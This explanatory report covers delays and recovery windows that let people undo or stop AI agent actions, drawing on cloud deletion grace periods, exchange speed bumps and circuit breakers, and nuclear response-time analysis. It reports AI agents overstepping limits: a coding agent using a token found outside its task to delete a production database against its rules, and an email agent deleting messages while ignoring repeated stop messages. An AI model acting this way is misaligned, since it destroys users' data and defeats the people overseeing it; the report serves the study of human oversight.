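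A company that encrypts its data needs the key to read it, so deleting the key makes the data unreadable. One key may protect many files and databases, and AWS keeps no record of how much data each key has encrypted. AWS therefore doesn't let customers delete a key immediately. They schedule the deletion and choose a wait of 7 to 30 days, with 30 as the default. They can cancel during the wait, but nobody can recover the key afterwards.

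The key stops working as soon as the customer schedules its deletion. If a payroll program needs the key the next morning, the program fails, and somebody can investigate while the key is still recoverable. The failure reveals the mistake, whereas a hold relies on somebody to read a notice and recognise the mistake. The customer can also set an alarm for any attempt to use the key.

The wait gives a warning only if something tries to use the key before the wait ends. Suppose the payroll program runs every 30 days and an agent schedules the deletion on a random day. A 30-day wait will include a payroll run, but a seven-day wait has only a 7 in 30 chance of including one (about 23%). If the key protects an archive that the company opens once a year, a 30-day wait has only about an 8% chance of giving a warning.

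AWS's *Schedule key deletion* mentions two features that help with rarely used keys. The deletion screen shows when each key was last used, and a company can enforce a minimum wait across its account. Without that minimum, an agent clearing out old keys could choose a wait of seven days.

Some uses of a key don't fail during the wait, so they don't warn the company that it still needs the key. Many AWS services use the main key only to unlock a second key, which encrypts the data. A disk with an unlocked second key keeps working until the service needs the main key again. If that doesn't happen until a server restarts after the wait, the company finds out too late to save the key. Other keys come in pairs, with a public half for encrypting messages and a private half that AWS holds for reading them. Outsiders who have the public half can keep sending encrypted messages during the wait without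 seeing an error or triggering the alarm. Once AWS deletes the private half, nobody can read those messages.

AWS advises customers who are unsure about deleting a key to disable it instead, because they can switch it back on at any time. A company could let its agents disable keys but allow only people to delete them.

### Who can skip the wait

Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's service for storing keys, passwords and certificates, keeps deleted items for 7 to 90 days (90 by default). As at AWS, a deleted item stops working at once. But Microsoft also offers a purge, which destroys a deleted item before the period ends. Purging requires a separate permission, so a company can let one employee delete and another purge so that neither can destroy a key alone.

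An agent with permission to both delete and purge could destroy a key in two calls, seconds apart. It might purge a deleted vault to reuse its name, which is otherwise unavailable until the recovery period ends. An agent that tries to rebuild the vault under the same name before then gets an error. Purging the old vault would clear the error, but the company could no longer recover it.

Customers can block this shortcut by turning on purge protection, which is off by default. Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault recovery management with soft delete and purge protection* explains that neither administrators nor Microsoft can then override the wait or turn the protection off. This also protects customers from an attacker who steals an administrator's password or deceives Microsoft's support staff. However, a customer who chooses a 90-day wait when creating a vault cannot shorten it later.

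Even a successful recovery may be incomplete. Deleting a whole vault also removes its subscriptions to event notifications and the record of who may use it. Recovering the vault doesn't restore these, so the company has to recreate them. Keeping a copy of those settings elsewhere would make this much faster.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent took nine seconds to delete the company's production database, the one its customers relied on. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a test copy of the system when it came across a mismatched credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting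 a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's software.

The agent needed an API token, a string of characters that authorises requests from software, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes. The agent used the token to send Railway a single request, and Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.

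When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy. A model's account of its own mistake is weak evidence of what caused it. The agent also cited a rule in its instructions against destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. That rule was written for commands that change stored code, but its purpose clearly covered deleting a database too, and it didn't stop the agent.

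The volume's backups seemed to have been deleted too, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers no longer had accounts in the restored database, although the payment processor was still charging them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

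On Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the restoration took only 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, made contact with Crane. Railway keeps off-site backups in case of hardware failures and natural disasters. According to Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the deletion request had also marked the backups as deleted, which made them look unavailable. Most of the outage therefore seems to have been spent finding out that a copy existed and reaching someone who could restore it.

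Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its account dashboard. Deletions made through its API, which programs use to send requests directly, had no such window. If they had, the database would still have gone offline at once, because a volume can't be used while it is waiting to be deleted. But Crane publicly alerted Railway within ten minutes, so he would have had more than 47 hours left to cancel the deletion, and PocketOS would probably have been working again that afternoon.

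Railway's staff already knew about the gap. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer deleted the wrong one of two volumes through the same API call and lost a production database (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgres volume lost*). An employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. A week after the PocketOS deletion, Railway announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026) that the API now had the same window.

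Crane writes that Railway offered only tokens with full powers. Abdelwahab replies for Railway that it did offer tokens limited to one project, but concedes that the page for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. A narrower token could have stopped the agent, while a recovery window would have limited the damage whatever the token allowed.

### A timer that a person can cancel

In *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, Abdelwahab explains how the dashboard's window works. Railway first checks that the person requesting the deletion is an administrator, then starts a workflow, a background process that may have to wait two days. An ordinary program could lose its timer if it crashed, so Railway uses Temporal, software that records each step of a workflow and can resume it after a failure.

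The workflow stores a deletion date 48 hours ahead in the volume's record and emails the administrators. If somebody sends a cancel signal within that time, the workflow clears the date and restores the volume. Otherwise, a second workflow disconnects the volume from the customer's software and destroys the data on the disk.

If the waiting workflow fails, it clears the deletion date and reports the error, so the volume stays intact. But the code that starts the workflow deletes the volume immediately if the request doesn't ask for a delay, or if the user's identity or the record of the change is missing. It would be safer to delay or refuse such a request, since missing information can be a sign that something has gone wrong. The PocketOS request reached an older part of the API and may never have run this code, but the same failure can happen in any design where the caller has to ask for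 the delay.

The 48-hour window can also expire over a normal weekend. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on Friday, the data is gone when the administrators return 63 hours later, at 9 a.m. on Monday. Crane noticed the PocketOS deletion within minutes, but a company that closes at weekends can't count on noticing so quickly. It would need a window of at least three days, or somebody on call who reads the email.

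### What the window costs users

A soft-deleted volume still takes up space. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, an anonymous customer on Railway's free plan says they deleted a service and then could not install a new copy because the old volume still counted towards the plan's limit. They were told that customers cannot force the deletion, so they had to wait up to 48 hours to correct what may have been a five-minute job.

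Other users couldn't tell that their deletions had worked. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon reported that Railway's command-line tool said a volume had been deleted but still listed it afterwards. The user concluded that the command had failed and tried again in several ways, but the first attempt had succeeded and the volume was in its 48-hour retention period. The user suggested a message such as "queued for deletion — retained for 48h", which would have made the other four attempts unnecessary.

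In August 2026, a Railway user made the same mistake (alfer-svg, 2026, *Detached volume cannot be deleted*). The user tried to delete the volume through the API, the command line and Railway's own AI agent, and even attached it to a temporary service so as to delete both together. The same project contained a live database on a volume with a very similar name. An agent could easily make the same mistake, and each new attempt would be another chance to delete the wrong volume. As with a hold, the software should tell the agent that the action is pending and when it will take effect.

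Recovery can also be confusing. *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026) describes an anonymous customer's attempt to recover a deleted volume by attaching it to a running service. The tool reported success, but the files remained inaccessible and the customer lost the data, which came only from a development system. Railway explained that a volume is frozen during its grace period and that customers should recover it through a link emailed to administrators.

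*cancel deletion of reattached Postgres volume* describes how a Railway customer, egartei5, accidentally deleted a database service, then recreated it and reattached the volume. The website worked again and the problem seemed fixed, but the volume was still scheduled for deletion. If the customer hadn't noticed the date, Railway would have destroyed a working production database when the 48 hours ran out. Reattaching a volume should either cancel its deletion or be blocked until someone cancels it.

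Storage also costs money, though often not much. meirelon estimated the price of a 116-megabyte volume at about two cents a month. At that rate, a company that deletes 100 gigabytes a day would have about 200 gigabytes waiting in a 48-hour window, which would cost roughly $35 a month. A 30-day window would hold 3,000 gigabytes and cost about $500 a month. Keys are cheaper to keep. Microsoft generally doesn't charge for deleted items in Key Vault, because nobody can use them, but it does charge for some recently used keys held in special hardware.

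Reserved names cause more trouble for automated work. Developers often have a program build a test system, run some checks and delete everything, several times a day. If the test system includes a vault with a fixed name and 90 days of purge protection, every run after the first fails until the 90 days are over. Developers can avoid this by giving each vault a new name, or by leaving purge protection off for test systems that contain nothing of value.

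A long window can also conflict with a legal duty to erase data. Under the EU's data protection law, people can in many cases require a company to erase their personal data without undue delay. A 48-hour window is unlikely to be a problem, but a 90-day window that nobody can shorten is harder to reconcile with that duty, even if the data is hidden in the meantime. Backups raise the same difficulty. According to Railway's *Backups*, the company keeps monthly backups for 89 days, so a customer's record may remain there long after it is deleted from the live database. Companies that handle many erasure requests could use a shorter window for personal data than for other data.

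### Deletions that bypass the window

The API was one of several ways around Railway's window. A customer can also wipe a volume, which empties it but leaves it in place. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) asked for help after replacing a volume and was told that deletion allows 48 hours for recovery but wiping does not. Wiping a volume also deletes its backups. An agent that wipes a volume because that sounds milder than deleting it would therefore do more lasting damage.

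A recovery window for deleted volumes doesn't cover data deleted by commands inside the database. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad describes losing bookings, customer details and financial records to a single database command. The volume still existed, so the window never started. docrocket-mad had read about PocketOS and asked for the same recovery, but was told that Railway couldn't undo individual database commands without a backup. A coding agent is probably more likely to cause this kind of loss than to delete a volume, because many agents can run database commands as part of their normal work, while few need to delete volumes. docrocket-mad proposed that Railway's databases include a built-in check that intercepts destructive commands.

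Other cloud companies have similar gaps. Akamai's *Delete a volume*, for instance, warns that its delete command cannot be undone. An agent that works with several providers may therefore be able to reverse an action at one but not at another. Documentation can also be out of date. In August 2026, Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* still described deletion through the API as permanent, three months after the company had added the recovery window. That error was harmless, but documentation that listed a nonexistent window could lead to permanent data loss.

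A company can look for such gaps by creating a disposable volume and deleting it through every route its agents could use, including the dashboard, the command line, the API, a wipe and a database command. If the company can't restore the data after one of these deletions, agents should need approval to use that route or have no access to it. Even if recovery windows covered every route, they would protect only against data loss, because they can't undo a leak.

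### Alerts and separate backups

The longest delay in any of these cases was a year, and it didn't help because nobody knew that a deletion was coming. In 2024 Google's cloud service deleted the systems of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members. According to Google Cloud, its staff had left a field blank when they used an internal tool, so the system assigned the account a one-year term and deleted everything when the term ended. Google notifies customers before it carries out a deletion they have requested, but the software didn't treat this as a customer's request, so UniSuper received no warning.

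Railway emails administrators, but people can miss the email or forget the deadline. In *Postgres DB Recovery* (2026), a customer who had deleted a production volume minutes earlier asked whether a backup existed and was told to look for the restoration link, possibly in the spam folder. In *Deleted data*, willykleitinho knew the deletion date of two volumes but forgot it during a break of several months from programming, and asked for help a day too late. The projects were dormant, so nothing broke to remind the user. A second message shortly before the deadline might have saved the data.

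It also helps to show the deadline wherever people look for the missing item. Railway's command-line tool lists the date on which each volume is due to be deleted. Its dashboard, as meirelon pointed out, doesn't show volumes that are no longer attached to a service, although these are the most likely to be awaiting deletion. AWS keeps deleted disks in a recycle bin, and its *Recover deleted volumes from the Recycle Bin* shows how to list the date each disk will leave the bin. If an agent manages the administrators' inbox, the alert should also go somewhere else, because the agent might file it as a routine notice.

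Backups remain necessary because any recovery window eventually closes, but they help only if they survive the deletion of the original. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) reports that UniSuper kept copies in two regions, but Google's system deleted both, and members couldn't log in for about two weeks. The article credits the recovery to a backup with another provider. Google's account adds that backups in a separate Google storage service also survived.

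At least one copy of the data should require a password or token that no agent can find. The token that the agent found at PocketOS gave access to everything in the company's Railway account, so the agent could have reached even a second copy elsewhere in that account. The protected copy should preferably be with another provider too, because a provider can lock its customers out, as Google did in May 2026 when it blocked Railway's account and took Railway offline.

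## What do stock exchange speed bumps and trading pauses show?

Stock exchanges deliberately use two kinds of delay. A speed bump holds incoming orders for a fixed time, a few thousandths of a second at most, so only computers can act during it. A trading pause is a halt triggered by a sharp price move. Pauses last from a few seconds to the rest of the day, and the longer ones give people time to think. Exchanges record the time of every order, so researchers can study these delays more closely than they can study a cancelled email.

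### How a 350-microsecond delay works

Shares in one company trade on many exchanges, and news of a price change on one takes a moment to reach the others. Suppose a market maker, a firm that continuously offers both to buy and to sell, is offering shares at $50.00 on two exchanges. Heavy buying pushes the price on the first exchange up to $50.05. Until the market maker updates its offer on the second exchange, a faster trader can buy there at $50.00 and sell elsewhere at $50.05, a practice called latency arbitrage.

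In *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, Judge Rosenbaum (2026) cites a British regulator's estimate that latency arbitrage costs investors about $5 billion a year in just one part of the world's securities markets. Market makers protect themselves from it by offering worse prices or fewer shares, so ordinary investors pay too.

The US exchange IEX counters latency arbitrage with 38 miles of coiled optical fibre. Every incoming order travels through the coil, which delays it by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second). Signals between the exchanges' data centres in New Jersey take 185 to 341 microseconds, so the delay is slightly longer than the slowest of these trips.

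The coil alone would not protect the market maker, because its price updates also pass through the coil, so both sides are delayed by 350 microseconds and the same side still wins. IEX's own software changes the result because prices from other exchanges reach it without passing through the coil. Suppose the fast trader's order and the news of the price change reach IEX at the same instant. While the order is in the coil, the software has 350 microseconds to cancel the $50.00 offer or raise its price, which it does by following a published formula, without human action.

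A hold on an AI agent's actions similarly has to let cancellations bypass the delay. If a company delayed every instruction to its email system by ten minutes, a manager's cancellation would be delayed too and arrive after the agent's message had gone out. If the hold lasts only a fraction of a second, the reviewer has to be a program.

### The dispute over IEX Options

IEX first used this design for stocks and then proposed it for options, contracts that give the holder the right to buy or sell a share at a set price by a set date. US exchanges list about 11,000 stocks but about 1.5 million options. When one stock's price changes, a market maker may have to update hundreds or thousands of option prices, and any it updates too slowly are exposed to latency arbitrage.

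The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved IEX Options on 18 September 2025. Citadel Securities, a trading firm that accounts for about 30% of US options volume, asked a federal appeals court to overturn the approval.

Citadel mainly objected that the delay unfairly favours market makers who use IEX's protection, because the protection works in only one direction. If a market maker offers an option at $2.00 and the stock rises, making the option worth $2.05, IEX cancels or reprices the offer. But if the stock falls and the option is worth only $1.95, IEX leaves the offer at $2.00, and a buyer can still overpay. Traders can't easily avoid this by trading elsewhere, because the rules generally require orders to go to whichever exchange displays the best price.

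The Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit rejected all of Citadel's arguments on 29 May 2026. It accepted that IEX treats market makers differently, but the law forbids only unfair discrimination. Market makers must keep offering prices on a very large number of options, so they run a risk that other traders don't. The court found it reasonable to protect them in proportion to that risk, especially because the SEC expected them to respond by offering better prices to everyone.

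Citadel also argued that market makers could back out of trades. The court replied that an order in the coil has not yet been matched with an offer, so there is no trade to back out of. Undo-send similarly holds an email before it goes out, while true recall retrieves one that has already been sent.

The two sides also disagreed about how to measure the effect on ordinary investors. IEX estimated that its protection would be active for less than 0.001% of the trading day on average, or under a quarter of a second. For some options it could reach 0.2%, or about 47 seconds. Citadel wanted to know the share of orders affected instead. The court accepted the SEC's answer that latency arbitrageurs concentrate their orders in the moments when the protection is active, so a high share could mean that it was working. That is a fair criticism of Citadel's measure, but neither measure shows how many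 ordinary investors' orders are affected.

The ruling is weak evidence that the delay improves options trading. The court asked only whether the SEC had reached a reasonable conclusion, which is a lenient standard, and the exchange had no trading data because it hadn't opened. The SEC relied partly on comments from five market makers who described latency arbitrage as a costly problem. One was spending at least $10 million a year to reduce it, and another had left the business. These firms had first-hand knowledge, but they stood to gain from the protection.

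IEX (2025) originally planned to open the options exchange at the end of March 2026. By the time of a later SEC notice, it had announced a new date of 2 October 2026. The exchange opened that day, according to OCC (2026), the clearing house that settles its trades.

IEX's *Trading Hours and Holidays* gives a tentative schedule for adding options in six stages, ending on 30 October. IEX expects market makers to use the protection for some options but not all. Researchers will be able to compare protected and unprotected options, but they will need to be careful, because market makers will probably protect the options they consider riskiest.

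### Whether speed bumps improve trading

Rosenbaum recounts that 24% of trading on IEX, a stock exchange, once took place during the 0.007% of the trading day (about 1.6 seconds) when its software detected that prices were about to change. Ordinary investors could hardly have timed their orders so precisely, so the figure is strong evidence that fast traders were targeting out-of-date prices. It doesn't show whether stopping them made trading cheaper for everyone else.

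The 2018 paper *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery*, by Hu, an economist at the SEC, examined IEX's change from a private trading venue to a full exchange in 2016. Stocks moved to the new exchange in stages, so Hu could compare those that had moved with those that had not. The results suggested that the change did not harm the wider market and modestly improved it. But becoming an exchange also made IEX's prices more prominent, so the delay may not explain all of the improvement.

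The Canadian exchange TSX Alpha tried a less even-handed design in 2015, delaying most orders by a random one to three milliseconds but exempting certain orders that market makers use to post prices. Large investors often buy on several exchanges at once, so market makers on Alpha could see an investor's purchases on the faster exchanges and withdraw their own offers while the investor's order on Alpha was still waiting.

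Researchers disagree about whether Alpha's delay raised trading costs across the market. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) found that Alpha's market makers gained while trading became more expensive across the market. *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (Anderson, Andrews and colleagues, 2018) found no evidence that market-wide trading costs changed. Alpha changed its fees at the same time, which makes the effect of the delay harder to isolate.

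NYSE American copied IEX's 350-microsecond delay in 2017 and removed it in 2019. The removal may have been a commercial decision, so it isn't good evidence that the delay harmed traders. IEX has kept its delay and grown slowly. According to OCC, IEX handled just over 4% of all US stock trading in the third quarter of 2026, or about 8.5% of trading on exchanges, so a delay of this size evidently doesn't drive all customers away.

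### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

In the flash crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell about 1,000 points within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. The SEC and the US futures regulator published their report on the crash that September. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* sets out the report's timeline.

Investors were already nervous about European government debt when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. A program completed the sale in about 20 minutes, although the fund had once taken five hours to make a sale of similar size.

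From 2:41 to 2:44 the E-Mini's price fell about 3%. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, had bought some of the contracts and were now selling them too. In the 15 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The price fell another 1.7%. Offers to buy had shrunk from $6 billion that morning to $58 million.

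At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at CME, the Chicago exchange where the E-Mini trades, paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, there was less pressure to sell and more interest in buying. The E-Mini's price stabilised and began to rise.

CME Group credits the pause with the recovery because it let traders enter, change or cancel orders. The official report also described a pause as an effective way to give traders time to reassess and programs time to reset. CME Group has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but its explanation is plausible. At the rate of the previous 15 seconds, high-frequency traders would have traded about 9,000 contracts during the five-second pause. That is therefore enough time for a trading program to change what it is doing, though a person could hardly work out what had happened.

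A single recovery after a pause does not prove that the pause caused it. The safeguard activates only when prices have moved very sharply, and by then they may be low enough to attract buyers anyway. Individual stocks also recovered, mostly by 3 p.m., although they had no such safeguard and the fall was too small to trigger a market-wide halt. The E-Mini's recovery may have helped them, because traders use its price as a guide.

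Trading pauses may also do harm. When the pound fell sharply within minutes in October 2016, CME paused trading in its futures on the currency. According to The DESK's *SEC report on algo trading highlights lack of joint oversight*, the Bank of England concluded that these pauses might have made the fall worse. The pound continued to trade elsewhere, and traders there had probably lost a price they relied on. Pausing one AI agent could cause similar trouble if other agents depend on its output and keep acting on old information.

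The crash also shows how a badly chosen rate limit can fail. The mutual fund's program limited its sales by aiming for 9% of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute. When other programs began passing contracts back and forth, that number rose and the fund's program sold faster. An agent limited to a percentage of a company's outgoing email would also speed up if other agents malfunctioned and sent thousands of messages, so a cap meant to limit harm should be a fixed number.

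However, the fund may not deserve most of the blame. According to CME Group, the fund made less than 5% of the sales in the three and a half minutes before the lowest price, and more than half of its sales came while prices were rising. Its program kept selling until 2:51, more than five minutes after the pause. A pause allows time for a change of plan but doesn't cause one, so someone still has to change the program's instructions or switch it off.

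### Pauses for single stocks

While the E-Mini was recovering, the trouble spread to individual stocks. Many trading firms had programs that shut down automatically after a sharp price move. Staff then had to decide whether the prices were real, how much money the firm might lose, and whether a disaster had happened that they hadn't heard about. Some switched to manual trading but could handle only a few stocks. *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*, published by the US securities industry trade association SIFMA, also describes trading systems pausing in response to the fall.

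Each shutdown made sense for the firm, but together they left some stocks with almost no buyers. A few shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices over 60% away from their 2:40 levels, so investors who had sold at a 50% loss had to accept it. A company whose agents all stop at the first sign of trouble could have a similar problem if its staff cannot take over the work.

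Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, said that same month that the regulator was working with exchanges on a pause for single stocks. It began on 10 June 2010 for companies in the S&P 500. If a stock's price moved by 10% within five minutes, all US exchanges stopped trading it for five minutes, while the rest of the market carried on. Because the pause applied at every exchange, traders could not move to another one, unlike when CME paused trading in the pound.

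Five minutes is long enough for a person to check the news, call a colleague and correct a program. But such a pause begins only after the price has moved, so it can't prevent the trades that trigger it. The official report therefore raised the idea of price bands, which US exchanges began using in 2013. Exchanges now refuse trades outside a band around a stock's recent average price. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, a five-minute pause begins.

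A similar band might suit an agent that sets prices for an online shop. The harness could refuse any change that would move a price by more than 5% in a day. If the agent kept trying to exceed the limit, the harness would pause it and call a person. Ordinary price changes would take effect without delay, and the harness would block a price with a misplaced decimal point before customers saw it.

Price bands can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, a day of steep falls, they caused more than 1,200 pauses. Many affected exchange-traded funds, which hold collections of shares. Traders struggled to value a fund while some of its shares were not trading, so pauses in shares made fund prices less reliable. A safeguard that gives one person five minutes to think is also much less useful when it stops hundreds of things at once, because nobody can review each one carefully.

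### Measuring the fall in time

The US stock market can also pause all trading. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 halts trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall halts it for another 15, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. On 9 March 2020, as fear of the coronavirus spread and the price of oil collapsed, the index fell 7% within minutes of opening.

Bloomberg's *S&P 500 Plunges 7%, Triggering Market-Wide Stock Trading Halt* reports that the index dipped slightly further when trading resumed, then recovered to about 5.5% below the previous day's close by mid-morning. It ended the day 7.6% down, below the level that had triggered the halt. A strategist quoted in Fortune's *Market-wide stock trading halts after S&P 500 plunges 7%* (2020) said that such halts let people step back and reassess. The 15-minute halt may have prevented a panic that morning, but it didn't change investors' view of the economy,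 and there was no reason to expect it to.

The halt could also have come sooner. IEX's *Price Discovery During Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* calculates that it took 4 minutes and 13 seconds to trigger, although the true value of the index had fallen far enough one second after the market opened. The official index was partly out of date because it used the previous day's closing price for any stock that hadn't yet traded that morning.

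Triggers for pausing AI agents can have the same fault. If a company pauses its agents when they have spent $5,000 but calculates the total from a bill that updates every six hours, they could spend far more before the pause begins. The harness should keep its own total and update it with every purchase.

The right trigger can also depend on the time of day. When US stock exchanges are closed and fewer people are trading, CME pauses its S&P 500 futures for two minutes if the price moves more than 3.5% within an hour, according to CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A company could set lower thresholds for agents that work overnight, though the pause would need to be longer than two minutes if the person on call was asleep.

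### China's breaker and the rush to sell

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of January 2016 and abandoned it within a week. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7%.

The breaker closed the market on 4 January, the first day of trading under the new rule. On 7 January the index fell 5% soon after opening, and trading stopped for 15 minutes. About two minutes after trading resumed, the index was down 7%, and the breaker closed the market for the day, less than half an hour after it had opened. The regulator suspended the breaker from the next day.

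The regulator said that the breaker had produced a "magnet effect", in which having a threshold makes prices more likely to reach it. Once the index had fallen by 5%, investors knew that a further fall of two percentage points would stop them selling until the next day. Anyone who might need to sell had a reason to sell immediately, and those sales pushed the index closer to the threshold. The 15-minute halt may have increased the selling by giving investors time to work this out.

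The speed of the second fall on 7 January fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Investors had other reasons to sell, including a weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. The index also fell by about 5% on 11 January, when no breaker was in force. The breaker probably sped up the earlier falls rather than starting them.

The gap between thresholds may matter. In China the final threshold was only two percentage points beyond the first. In the United States the second is six points beyond the first and triggers only another 15-minute halt, so American investors who waited after the first halt on 9 March 2020 ran little risk of being shut out for the day. But market conditions also differed, so comparing the two cases can't settle how large the gap should be.

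A known threshold could also change how AI agents behave. Suppose ten agents buy supplies for a company, which pauses all of them once their combined spending reaches $10,000 in a day. If the agents can see that the total is $9,000, an agent trying to finish its task has a reason, even without anything like panic, to order immediately before the others use up the remaining $1,000. It might skip a price comparison it would otherwise have made.

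If the company hid the total, agents wouldn't know when to hurry, but they also couldn't plan around the pause and might be stopped halfway through a set of orders. The company could instead give each agent its own $1,000 allowance. No agent would then gain by ordering before the others, although one with an unusually expensive task might need a person to raise its limit.

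## How long must a delay be for a person to step in?

Five seconds was enough for trading programs to change their behavior in May 2010, but a person usually needs longer to stop an AI agent. The person has to notice the action, understand it, decide that it is wrong, and reach a control that works. The delay has to last longer than these four steps take in total.

### The time budget

Nuclear power plants need a similar calculation, because a fire can leave operators only minutes to act. Under NRC (2012), guidelines from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Electric Power Research Institute, analysts start with the time between the beginning of an event and irreversible damage, then subtract the time that passes before operators acknowledge a warning. The remainder is the time available. They then estimate how long operators need to diagnose the problem, decide what to do and do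 it. An action is feasible only if this takes less than the time available.

In the earlier example, the manager saw the notice about the wrong-price email three minutes into a ten-minute hold, then needed two minutes to find the error and one to cancel. That left four of the seven available minutes unused. The NRC divides the time left over by the time required, which here gives a margin of 133%. If the email were longer and took five minutes to check, the manager would need six minutes, and the margin would fall to 17%, or one minute, which a single phone call could use up.

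The guidelines count travel, collecting tools, putting on protective clothing and getting through locked doors as part of the time required. Office workers face milder obstacles. If the cancel button is on a work laptop, a manager who reads the notice on a phone has to get to the laptop, log in and perhaps connect to the company's network. A button in the notice would save most of that time. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) recommends that such controls be as quick to reach as an emergency stop button.

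### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, saw an agent deleting her email and couldn't stop it from her phone. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions by chat. Yue had asked it to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to.

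Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's post and describes her screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept executing commands, and Yue had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it.

By 6:01 Yue had noticed the problem, understood it and decided to stop the agent. She spent the rest of the time trying to stop it, first by sending messages for two minutes, which didn't work, and then by running to the computer. A countdown before each deletion would have helped her only if she could have cancelled the deletion from her phone.

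Her instruction to wait was also only a line in the conversation, not a rule in the harness. Yue explained that her large inbox triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier conversation to make room for more, and that the agent lost the instruction in the process. The same instruction had worked on a small test inbox. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had already deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find.

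OpenClaw treated some messages as commands to stop, but apparently not the ones Yue sent. A version released just after the incident added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list, according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). With that list, her message at 6:01 would have stopped the agent. "Stop don't do anything" might still have failed, because the software accepts a stop phrase only when it is the whole message. A stop button is safer, because people in a hurry shouldn't have to guess the right words.

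Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, puts the loss at more than 200 emails, but Yue could probably have recovered them. A comment among the agent's commands says it planned to "trash" old messages, and Gmail keeps messages in the trash for 30 days unless the user empties it, according to Google's *Gmail messages are missing*. Yue's post doesn't mention whether she restored the emails, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent attempted to delete them. If they were in the trash, Yue had a grace period of 30 days, as long as the agent didn't empty the trash too.

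### Why the average is a poor guide

Even with a working button, response times vary widely. Most people might answer a notice within a few minutes, but some will be driving, asleep or in a meeting. If a company sets its hold to the average response time, the hold will end before many of the slower people respond. The NRC gives the example of a valve that the quickest operators can adjust in 15 to 20 minutes. All 65 crews that tried it finished within 35 minutes, and under the guidelines, analysts should plan for 35 minutes rather than 20.

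The share of harmful actions that people stop during a hold is the product of three probabilities:

share stopped = P(notice seen) × P(mistake recognised) × P(response time within the delay)

Whether a person steps in during a delay depends on the chance that somebody reads the notice, the chance that this person recognises the mistake, and the chance that someone who recognises it cancels the action in time.

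Nuclear analysts often estimate the third probability by assuming that response times follow a lognormal distribution, in which most responses are fairly quick and a few are very slow. Shalabi's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* gives the formula for the chance that a crew fails to respond in time. The chance that it succeeds is therefore Φ(ln(*D*/*m*)/*σ*), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, *D* is the time available, *m* is the median response time and *σ*, the log standard deviation, measures how widely the times vary.

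Suppose, for illustration, that the median is four minutes and *σ* is 1, so that about two thirds of responses take between 1.5 and 11 minutes. A 30-second hold covers only about 2% of responses, and a four-minute hold covers half. Slow responses raise the average to 6.6 minutes, but a hold of that length still misses 31% of responses. A ten-minute hold covers about 82% and a one-hour hold more than 99%. To cover 95%, the company needs a hold of about 21 minutes, or five times the median.

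Shalabi's version first subtracts the time needed to carry out the response from the time available. If the manager needs five minutes to get to a laptop, a ten-minute hold leaves only five for noticing the email, understanding it and deciding to cancel. If those steps take a median of four minutes, 59% of responses come in time, compared with 82% if the full ten minutes were available for them.

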